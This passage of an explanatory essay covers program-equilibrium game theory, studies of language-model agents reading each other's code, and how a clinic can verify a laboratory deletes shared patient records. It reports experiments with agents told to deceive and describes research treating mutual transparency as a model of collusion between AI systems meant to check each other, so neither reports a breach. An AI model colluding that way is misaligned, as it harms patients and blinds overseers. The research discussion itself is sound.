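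Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version with limited computing time. Their program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other side will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, and some 95% predicted that both copies would defect. In fact both cooperate, provided that they may search for long enough proofs. The argument goes roughly like this:

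1. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Here it is "if the programs can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate".
2. If the programs can verify the sentence, they can also verify that they will both cooperate.
3. DUPOC cooperates once it has verified that the other side will. The sentence is therefore true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof of the sentence. The programs can find this proof, so they cooperate.

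The same logic can also leave both players worse off. Two copies of a seemingly kinder program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect, end up defecting. Even short programs like these are hard to predict. Nobody had settled what happens when the two kinds of program meet until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did so in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

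A simple search through all possible proofs takes exponentially longer as the proofs get longer. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs would finish almost instantly if the first proof they tried were the right one, so an agent could help by sending the proof along with its code. DUPOC defects against a well-meaning program whose code is too complicated to analyse, which gives everyone a reason to write clear code.

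They imagine human institutions doing something similar. The clinic and the laboratory would each adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, inspect the other's rules and staff, and sign a statement based on the inspection records. The statement would give each side the knowledge its own policy requires, without adding penalties. It would lose its value if the laboratory changed its practices after the inspection.

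### Language models that see each other's programs

Large neural networks fit this theory poorly. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can derive a short proof from them that an agent will honour a retention limit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that conditional cooperation is difficult to achieve with black-box neural policies. Comparing hashes would show whether two agents use the same model, but the clinic's agent and the laboratory's behave differently because they have different prompts. Each prompt may contain its principal's private limits, which the other side shouldn't read. Many companies also keep their models' weights secret.

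Agents can avoid some of these problems by writing an ordinary program that acts for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing whether language models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models probably do better, but a hostile laboratory might write a program to fool its reader, and the test included no programs written for that purpose.

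Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs for two games, read each other's previous program and revise their own over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Agents told to cooperate without deception lost a moderate number of points to the others. In a simulation where successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, agents that maximised their own score displaced both, so being able to read each other's programs did not guarantee cooperation.

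*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) has players publish their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all, and the decision may depend on the other's published strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the deciding player's. Of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took everything came last because only one other strategy shared with it.

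The payoffs favoured cooperation, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. More importantly, the model always applied the published strategy, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another, as a real laboratory could. Reading the other side's code or strategy is therefore useful only with attestation or other evidence that it is the one in use. Glass also describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

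A clinic could get some of the benefit by asking to see only the part of the laboratory's system that enforces the policy. This part could be a short program that sits between the laboratory's agent and the results and blocks every export the policy forbids. The clinic could read the program and check its attestation without learning anything about the agent's model.

Greater openness can also help agents work against other people's interests. Duclaux and colleagues modelled agents with partial knowledge of each other, such as that they come from the same company. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the more the agents knew, the more they cooperated. The researchers treat this cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. If the clinic's and the laboratory's agents can each be sure the other won't report a breach, the patients are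 worse off.

### Why deletion is so hard to verify

Suppose another clinic, which has no rule about where its records stay, lets the laboratory keep an extract for 30 days. On day 30, the laboratory wipes the disk in front of an auditor. This proves that one copy is gone, but the laboratory could have made another on day 1, and copying leaves no mark on the original. To verify deletion, someone would have to search everywhere the data could be, including places the clinic doesn't know about.

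The other methods don't solve this problem. The second copy won't appear in a log, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish facts about particular data or calculations but can't show that no other copy exists. The clinic could add a few invented patients to the extract and watch for them elsewhere, but this would only catch a laboratory that used or leaked its copy. The clinic also knows the invented names, so the laboratory could accuse it of planting them wherever they turned up. If the overall chance of detection is 1%, deterring a laboratory that would gain 10 points by cheating takes a penalty above 1,000 points, which few laboratories would agree to deposit.

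A sealed environment makes deletion easier to check because the laboratory never holds readable records:

1. The clinic reads a program that answers the agreed queries, returns only summary tables and has no function for exporting records. It checks the attestation that this program is running.
2. It encrypts the extract and gives the key only to the sealed program.
3. Before each query, the program asks the clinic for fresh approval.
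4. After day 30, the clinic stops approving queries and the program erases the key. Any encrypted files left on the laboratory's disks are then useless.

The program shouldn't rely on its own clock for the deadline, because whoever runs the machine might set the clock back or restore a saved state from day 29. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier processor designs protected against such replays, but server processors no longer do. Requiring the clinic's approval makes both tricks much less useful.

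Instead of searching for copies, the clinic now has to be confident that none could have left the machine. A laboratory with physical access could have extracted the key on day 5, and no later check would reveal it. The machine should therefore be in the clinic or in a data centre that both sides trust. The program also has to refuse queries that would produce tables with one patient per row, since those tables would effectively be copies of the data.

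In the 60-day compromise, the records stay on the clinic's own machines, so the clinic can delete the extract itself. But the researchers log in and look at individual records, and no attestation can show that they didn't photograph the screen. To rule out such photographs, the laboratory would have to send its analysis program to the clinic and receive only tables. The program could still process individual records without anyone seeing them. The laboratory had listed access to individual records as a tradable preference, so its agent could offer to give up that access in exchange for more time.

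The agents can also limit the term to promises that somebody can check. "The laboratory will keep no copies after day 30" is hard to check because it depends on every disk and every employee. The clinic could instead require that only the attested program can decrypt the records, and only with an approval that the clinic stops giving on day 30. The clinic can check all of this itself, except whether somebody has tampered with the machine.
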